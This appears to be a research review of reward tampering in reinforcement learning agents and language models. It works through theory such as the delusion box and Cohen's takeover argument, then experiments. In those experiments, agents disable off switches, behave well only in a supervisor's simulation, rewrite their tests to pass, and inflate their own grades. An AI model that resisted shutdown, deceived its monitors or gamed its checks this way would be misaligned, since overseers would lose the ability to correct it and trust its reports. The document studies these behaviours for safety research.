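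Suppose a planning agent scores futures with its current reward function, and that function has already been rewritten, perhaps because of a bug, so that it always returns the maximum. The agent has no reason to resist a repair, because the future in which the user repairs the function gets the maximum score too. If the function instead rewards pressing a lever, the agent has a reason to resist the lever's removal, because it gives a low score to a future without the lever. Scoring futures with the current function prevents a motive to change that function, but it doesn't fix a bad function that the agent already has.

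It also doesn't stop the agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes, which requires an accurate world model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

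Opryshko and colleagues adapt the idea to value-based learners. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their program forecasts two policies, one trained with the experience and one without it. It scores both with its current reward model and values, and learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. An agent whose current model assigns no reward to pressing a lever would not learn from a first accidental press. The method needs initial data free of tampering. Otherwise, an agent that already valued the lever might reject the experiences that would lead it back to its task.

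### Why Q-learning and SARSA may differ

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be TI-ignoring by nature, and that some versions of SARSA may be TI-considering. They base this partly on *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies agents whose actions someone else can override.

Suppose a supervisor makes the agent in the lever room idle on half its steps, chosen at random. The lever gives 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent can disable the override in one step that gives no reward. A Q-learning agent computes its estimates as if it will always take the best next action, even if the supervisor then blocks that action. It therefore values pressing at 100 and disabling the override at 90, and it keeps pressing. A SARSA agent's estimates include the forced idling. While it keeps pressing, it values a press at 55 and disabling the override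 at 90, so it has a reason to disable the override.

Langlois and Everitt found this difference in a gridworld with an off switch. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning left the switch alone, while SARSA in its usual form went to disable it. But ignoring overrides is not always good. In another gridworld, Q-learning, unlike SARSA, drank a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made the agent's later actions largely random.

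Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't explain these results. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy. It updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the supervisor allowed. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the reward they earn, and agents trained with them disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky.

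Evolution strategies also learned to deceive a supervisor. In a third environment, the supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation before a real task and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning agents tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching them.

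These experiments involve overridden actions, so they apply to changed reward functions only by analogy. Q-learning ignores an intervention only if it appears as a replaced action. If the supervisor took the lever away instead, the world itself would change, and Q-learning could learn to avoid that.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents with unlimited computing power. They are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Between the agent and the world is a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace any observation, including the reward, before receiving it.

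The highest reward is 1, so a reward maximiser programs the box to output 1 forever once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since honest work can earn at most 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work gives 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two thirds sure the box exists, and possibly sooner.

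Agents that seek a fixed goal or correct predictions also use the box, but they have to replace their view of the world, whereas the reward maximiser only has to replace one number. It can still see what is happening around it and act on it. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it "does not lose its capacity to reason".

This matters once the world can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, and the simpleton gets 0. Maximising reward is then the same as keeping the original code intact, so the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent designed only to survive.

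This argument depends heavily on its special case, which considers only an intact agent and a simpleton, with nothing in between. The case also assumes that the agent knows its environment and still receives true information about the world alongside the false reward. Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments, not theorems, although they expect the conclusion to hold more widely.

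### What protection is worth

A simpler model shows how strong the motive for protection would be. Suppose the agent has seized its signal and gets a reward of 1 per step, but at each step there is a chance p that it loses the signal for good and gets 0 from then on. Its value is

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, or V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

| Chance of loss per step | Value at γ = 0.999 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
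| 0.01 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9.99 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

With γ = 0.999, cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the agent's future more than five times as valuable, although its reward stays at 1. The agent would go without reward for up to 154 steps to achieve that cut, even if the risk stayed at 0.01 during those steps. With γ = 0.9, it wouldn't give up even one step of reward. In the lever room, however, an agent with γ = 0.9 preferred the lever by the same margin as agents with any other γ. Heavy discounting weakens the motive to protect a seized reward much more than the motive to seize it.

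Prediction errors don't reveal this motive. Suppose the agent knows that its designers will disconnect the lever in exactly 100 steps. With γ = 0.999, its value is about 95. Every step goes as predicted, so the prediction error δ is zero, even when the lever goes dead. Stopping the designers would raise the value to 1,000, so the agent still has a large incentive to act. If the lever instead has a 0.01 chance of being disconnected at each step, the error is about +0.9 on each safe step and about −90 when the lever is lost, which also averages out to zero.

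The motive to protect has a limit if protection means giving up reward. With γ = 0.999, once the risk is below about one in a million per step, even removing it completely isn't worth one unrewarded step. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.4%. An agent with a lever gives up reward to protect itself, because it can't press while it is barricading the door. After a full rewrite, the agent gets the maximum whatever it does, so protection loses it no reward and any reduction in risk is worth having. A simple learner would then be indifferent among its actions, but a planner could spend all its time on defence.

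The model also assumes that losing the signal gives a reward of 0, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its other rewards compare with that value. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that their ideal agents act as if death were a state with zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change behaviour in a task that never ends, but here it can reverse the agent's choice. If the scale ran from −1 to 0, a seized signal at its maximum would give 0, the same as being switched off. The agent would then have no reason to resist shutdown, although it would still resist going back to work for a negative reward.

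Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes increasingly confident of its own survival, whatever the true risk, because it has survived everything it has observed. This could make an agent neglect to protect itself, though it may still expect that some untried actions would be fatal.

### The argument that the agent would seek control

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to see its reward signal as the thing to maximise and then secure it against everyone else. In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

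The agent's experience fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. From that point, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody ever interferes.

The argument needs six assumptions:

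- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- Experiments to tell the two explanations apart are cheap.
- With enough possible actions, some plan for gaining lasting control probably exists.
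- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

Cohen thinks the agent would keep protecting its reward even after it was very safe. He says it might build defences against comets to raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Without discounting, that improvement is worth about eleven months of full reward. With γ = 0.999, the agent's entire future is worth only 1,000 steps of full reward, and the same improvement is worth less than a thousandth of one step's reward. The agent would therefore build the defences only if it cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, or if it could build them without giving up any reward.

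The motive could also appear before any tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of future tampering would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 earns 0.1 per step by doing its job and expects to seize a reward of 1 per step in 100 steps. If it were shut down now, it would lose about 914 in discounted future reward, roughly nine times the 100 it would lose if it expected to keep earning 0.1 forever.

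### Objections to the argument

An interviewer asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't edit the memory that holds its reward, which should be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so this would be a poor way to get reward for long. The agent might edit the memory, but it would still have to stop people from undoing the change. This answer assumes that the agent cares about reward far into the future. An agent that cared only about its next five rewards could edit the memory and ignore what happened after that.

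Cohen accepts that short horizons weaken his argument, because experiments then take up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. He also says the third assumption fails for an agent that has only played chess. That agent would find "I get reward for winning" far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores its games, so it would have little reason to test the theory about the computer. The argument is more plausible for agents that already need to understand computers, cameras and people to do their work.

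Turner raises a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, since an agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to guard it. Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done without pursuing reward. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to use the score to work out what counts as success. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it might be able to interfere with that observation. This seems right for such tasks, but it doesn't prove that the agent would treat reward the same way everywhere else. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms pursue reward, and notes that the writer Gwern thinks a broad range of them do.

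One commenter on Cohen's argument pointed out that understanding a source of reward is different from wanting it, so a planner might refuse to tamper for the same reason Byrnes gives for never having smoked. But a planner that doesn't want the reward might still want control of the reward process, to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. Quintin Pope has made this point about an AI and its reward button.

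The fifth and sixth assumptions are the hardest to check. When the interviewers pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that doing so is very hard. He also expects that people would shut down an agent that tampered openly without gaining control. A planner that understood this would have a reason to wait, so its good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of what it would do later. The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than Cohen's, namely that a far-sighted reward maximiser would value protection highly, whether or not it could get it.

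### A learner that has to lose the signal first

A simple Q-learner doesn't have this foresight. Suppose it has pressed a lever, with no risk of losing it, for long enough to value pressing at 1,000, with γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 per press. It has also tried bolting the door, which takes one step without reward, and values that at 999. Its designers then start to look in, with a 1% chance at each step of removing the lever. Bolting the door would cut that chance to 0.1%.

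A planner that learned of the new risk would bolt the door at once, because bolting it is worth about 495, compared with 91 for pressing without ever bolting it. The Q-learner has no way to use this information. Its table still lists pressing at 1,000 and bolting at 999, so it keeps pressing until the designers take the lever away.

That loss gives an error of −999. With a learning rate of 0.1, this error lowers the value of pressing to about 900, which is less than the value of bolting the door. The agent learns this only after losing the lever, so it affects what the agent does only if the designers put the lever back, in which case the agent will bolt the door first.

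Repeated training can give a Q-learner the missing experience. If developers restart the agent after each loss and keep its learned values, it can learn to guard its lever without representing what a designer is or why the lever disappears. It would guard only against the kinds of loss it had met in training, or ones it saw as similar, whereas a planner could prepare for a loss that had never happened.

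## Experiments with agents that can change their own reward

In the lever room, an agent tampers because tampering gives the highest reward. In the most detailed experiments so far, Metoyer gave agents a form of tampering that could add only a little to their reward. Almost all of them still failed to learn their task, even though solving it would have roughly doubled their reward. Language models that can set their own scores are closer to the lever room, because tampering gives them the highest score they can get.

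### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer's agents earn reward by relieving three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Researchers call such rewards homeostatic because the agent earns them by reducing a need, much as an animal reduces its hunger by eating. Some consider these rewards relatively safe because their fixed maximum gives an agent little reason to go to extremes.

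Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a small fixed amount per step. A view that is new in that episode takes 0.1 off the first need, and picking something up or opening a door brings the matching need to zero. If D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, the reward for a step is D before the step minus D after it. Over n steps, these rewards add up to

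(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

D is never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Discounting can't raise this limit, because every D between the first and the last is subtracted at the end of one step and added at the start of the next, when it is worth 1% less with γ = 0.99. The limit doesn't depend on how the needs fall, so it also holds for an agent that resets them.

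Resets after the first give very little reward. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 sixteen steps after a reset, and another reset then gives a reward of 0.03.

### Agents that relieved their needs and failed the task

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task quickly gives a reward of almost 1, on top of the reward for relieving needs. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it set all three needs to zero.

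The learner was PPO, and each run lasted two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, on average, over the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it:

| Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Steps spent on resets |
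|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% |

In KeyCorridor, no run out of 20 solved the task with the reset action, and all 20 did without it.

The DoorKey agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. They still collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward for relieving needs. With normalization on, agents that got only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need reward raised that to 20 of 20 when the needs grew slowly. Also adding the reset action, which let the agents satisfy the need signal themselves, cut it to 1 of 20, fewer than with the task reward alone.

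The reward favored solving the task. An agent that doesn't solve it can't earn more than 0.75. After the experiments, Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task for routes that solved it. In DoorKey, the best routes with one or two resets gave a discounted return of at least 1.462 on every layout, while the trained agents got about 0.7. The calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 window. However, the agents without the reset action had the same window, and most of them solved the task.

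The best way for these agents to earn their reward was to reset once or twice and then go to the goal, but they didn't find it. They therefore differ from the Q-learner that presses its lever because the lever's value is highest.

### Pressing that peaked and then fell

The agents didn't settle on resetting either. Metoyer used entropy to measure how evenly the policies spread probability over the seven actions. Entropy is 1.946 when all seven are equally likely. In the four DoorKey settings with the reset action, the median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94, so the agents were still acting almost at random.

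A random policy would use the reset action on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents used it less often than that when the needs grew slowly and more often when the needs grew quickly. With normalization on, resets fell from 25% of steps early in training (after 200,000 steps) to the 6.1% in the table when growth was slow, and from 71% to 27.0% when growth was fast.

The reward for a reset declined because the needs had little time to grow between resets, not because the agent had learned to predict the reward, though an observer might call this habituation. At the final rates, an agent with slow-growing needs reset them about every 16 steps, and one with fast-growing needs about every 4. In both cases the needs grew to roughly 0.1 between resets, so resetting more often would have gained almost nothing.

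Metoyer's experiments answer three of the four questions about stability, at least for this reward. The return from tampering stays finite, as proved above. The tampering persisted until training ended, though this looked less like a settled preference than a failure to learn anything better. It didn't escalate, because the agents reset their needs less often over time and had no larger signal to seek. Metoyer doesn't report the prediction errors, so we can't tell whether they vanished.

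### A price on each reset

Metoyer also penalized the agents for each reset, in the setting with slow growth and normalization on. A penalty of 0.01 barely helped, and only 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs solved it, and resets fell to 1% of steps. But these agents learned more slowly than those without a reset action, and in seven runs they still averaged at least one reset per episode.

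Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 per reset to fail, with about 3 runs solving the task. The reward from a typical reset helps explain why it worked. Resetting after 16 steps gives 0.03, which leaves a net gain of 0.02 with a penalty of 0.01 but a net loss of 0.07 with a penalty of 0.1. The higher penalty also discourages acting at random, since a random policy resets about 91 times in a full episode and so loses 9.1 instead of 0.91.

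### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 predictions failed. One of the failed predictions was that at least a fifth of the runs that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had. Most of these agents reached the goal by chance, often within the first 30,000 steps, and never learned to return. This differs from addiction, in which people give up things that used to matter to them, because tampering kept most of these agents from learning the task at all.

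Predictions about farming, the repeated dropping and picking up of the key, also failed, so it is risky to predict what a trained agent will do from the rewards alone. In DoorKey without the reset action, farming became more common as the needs grew faster, from 0 of 20 runs at a growth of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer expected the same in KeyCorridor, but the agents there farmed only for a while early in training and then solved the task. A formula based on how much reward a farming loop could yield predicted that lowering γ to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers in 10 runs, but there were still 7.

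Metoyer's untested explanation for the collapse has two parts. First, a random policy with the reset action already keeps its needs low and collects most of the 0.75, so the need reward mainly teaches the agent when to reset. Second, the goal reward is rare, and normalization scales it against a steady stream of small rewards from resets. The first part resembles a saturated group in GRPO. The second is harder to check because agents that got only the task reward never solved DoorKey with normalization off. Metoyer also didn't vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a lot for policies this close to random.

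A follow-up makes it less likely that the collapse was due to one badly designed reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a program to search for need rewards that helped agents learn, with four needs instead of three. Agents trained with the best reward from one search solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs without a reset action and in 4 of 20 with one. They again reset more often than chance early in training, then resets fell to 7.9% of steps. The search had never included a reset action, so it couldn't favor rewards that withstood one.

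Three of the four needs in this reward never grow back, so resets after the first gave almost no reward. At the final rate of one reset in about 13 steps, the fourth need grew to only 0.05 between resets, which made each reset worth about 0.001. The agents probably kept resetting because their policies were still nearly random, rather than for the reward.

### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in a Q-learner that played Snake on an 8-by-8 board. A seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" gave more reward but made the snake grow much more, which left less room to move. In one version the drug gave 1.5 times the seed's reward and added four squares, and in another it gave six times the reward and added eight.

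Agents trained with either drug earned less in total than agents whose drug did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled into a mediocre strategy that better exploration would have fixed.

The experiment is inspired by Redish's model but leaves out the surge that learning can't cancel. The drug is an ordinary reward, only larger, so a Q-learner can learn to predict it. Eating the drug isn't reward tampering either, since it is a legal move that the game scores as its designers intended.

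The test of the theory is also weaker than it looks. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that should guarantee addiction, (r − 1)/γ > 60, where r is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's and 60 is the number of squares that the snake doesn't fill at the start. The stronger drug doesn't meet this condition, although they write that it does. Its reward is 6 times the seed's, so with γ = 0.9 the left side is (6 − 1)/0.9, or about 5.6. The drug would have to give more than 55 times the seed's reward.

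The study also defines addiction as preferring the drug even though it leads to a worse position. A Q-learner that correctly maximizes discounted reward can have that preference whenever the immediate gain is large enough. On the four questions, the study offers only weak evidence of persistence. The agents' scores levelled off during training, and the agents still ate the drug when tested.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) provides a better testbed for tampering. It is a simulated 3D world in which the reward is the distance between two blocks, measured along one axis. The agent can push either block. Pushing one changes the reward only until the next update puts that block back, but pushing the other, the base block, adds the same amount to every later reward.

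The base block would make an interesting test because it differs from a full rewrite. Collecting an apple would still give more reward than idling, so the agent would have a reason to keep working, but it could also tamper more by pushing the block farther. Kumar and colleagues left extensive experiments for later, so they don't answer any of the four questions.

### Language models that grade themselves

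Africa and Ting tested actual reward tampering in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence. In one condition, a model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside score. In a third, it did not grade itself.

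The effect was clearest when Llama wrote summaries. When Llama's grade for its own summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside score stayed around 0.05. Without self-grading, the outside score was about 0.20. The gap between Llama's grade and the outside score averaged 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and the rest came from control of the reward. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

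Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model might treat good work and good grades as two sources of reward. But the grade was the only reward in this condition, so Mistral may just have kept the arithmetic ability it had before training.

The baseline in this experiment was a running average of past rewards. If it kept 90% of its old value in each round, it would close 90% of the gap to a steady reward in about 22 rounds, and training lasted 500 rounds. For most of that time, the advantage of a top grade should have been close to zero, yet the grades stayed high. This fits the earlier analysis of policy gradients, in which tampering persists after the learning signal has gone. Grades could not exceed 1, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would have sought higher grades.

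*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where the reward had more room to increase. A model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, and in this test the model evaluated itself. Its accuracy improved at first. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. This is reward hacking in a looser sense, since the model influenced the evaluator's verdict only through its solutions. But it does show escalation, in that the policy kept moving towards a larger reward while one was available. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

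A model that has settled on an easy reward may also be harder to change than one that hasn't. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own other answers. In many runs, a small language model answering 64 multiple-choice questions ended up giving mostly the same letter. A bonus for variety could prevent this collapse, but in some settings a bonus large enough to prevent it in a fresh model was too small to reverse it once it had happened. This too is reward hacking in a looser sense, but it suggests that whether the behaviour lasts can depend on the model's history as well as its current rewards.

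### Models that can rewrite their tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied tampering that takes more skill. They trained two small language models on programming problems with GRPO and let them rewrite the function that tested their code, but didn't tell them to do so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions:

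- In roughly the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests but rarely gained anything, because their own programs failed the new tests too.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that couldn't fail, and this kind of tampering dominated the rest of training.

Tampering took over once it began to increase the models' reward. It had not done so in the first two phases, so those phases alone could have wrongly suggested that the models would no longer tamper. Wu and Tang then made the problems easier. One model kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while the other solved fewer of them and did return. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. As in the lever room,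 the outcome depended on how much reward the models could get honestly.

This is good evidence that tampering persists once it succeeds. The models got better at tampering, but every successful rewrite earned the same maximum reward, so they couldn't get a larger one.

Wu and Tang's remedy resembles Metoyer's penalty for resets. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that was associated with taking shortcuts, and lowered the reward for outputs that showed it strongly. This suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the pattern while the model generated text.

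### Spread to new tasks

An agent might also escalate from minor cheating to controlling its reward. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this by training language models on tasks the models could game, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. In their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that the tampering survived standard countermeasures, but that its rates were low and nobody had confirmed it under natural conditions.

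This experiment involves actual reward tampering, and it is relevant to whether tampering persists and escalates. The models escalated towards more control over the reward signal, but the experiment doesn't show that they had grown dissatisfied with smaller rewards. Uuk and colleagues call the overall evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the concern but has serious limitations. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

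In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training. Wu and Tang cite it and two other studies as evidence that gaming a score can lead to wider misbehaviour, including deception that persists after training. The study concerns reward hacking in a looser sense than reward tampering. It is relevant to whether bad behaviour persists and broadens, but a model that becomes more deceptive isn't necessarily seeking more reward.

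Tampering can also last without any change to a model's weights. Some agents improve themselves by editing their harness, the code that connects the model to its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit these edits, so tampering can build up across versions. An edit that disables a test works like a one-time rewrite, because the test stays disabled even if no later version tampers again.

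### Spread to other agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents working on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to pass that test, usually by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer, rather than honestly failing the test or reporting it.

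Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

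Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Agents that continued to a second problem in the same conversation cheated on it 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

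Vaid studied reward hacking in a looser sense, mostly without agents changing the tests, and the models' weights stayed fixed. The agents therefore learned nothing from reward, so there was no prediction error that could vanish or learned value that could grow. Cheating often persisted within a single conversation, but in the networks it stopped at the next problem. It became more common across the group, though nothing suggests that any individual agent was aiming for a larger reward.

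Training can add to this kind of spread. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on coding tasks with automated graders. The models had learned about possible exploits from their prompts or earlier training, and reinforcement learning made them use such exploits more. Agents built on small models then led stronger models to cheat. Cheating solutions also survived when a system combined several agents' work, and some systems sent more tasks to the agents that cheated.

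This is again reward hacking in the looser sense, and it shows how cheating can escalate without any agent seeking more reward. If a system gives more work to whichever agent scores highest, an agent that gets the highest score by cheating will get more work, even if it wasn't seeking more.
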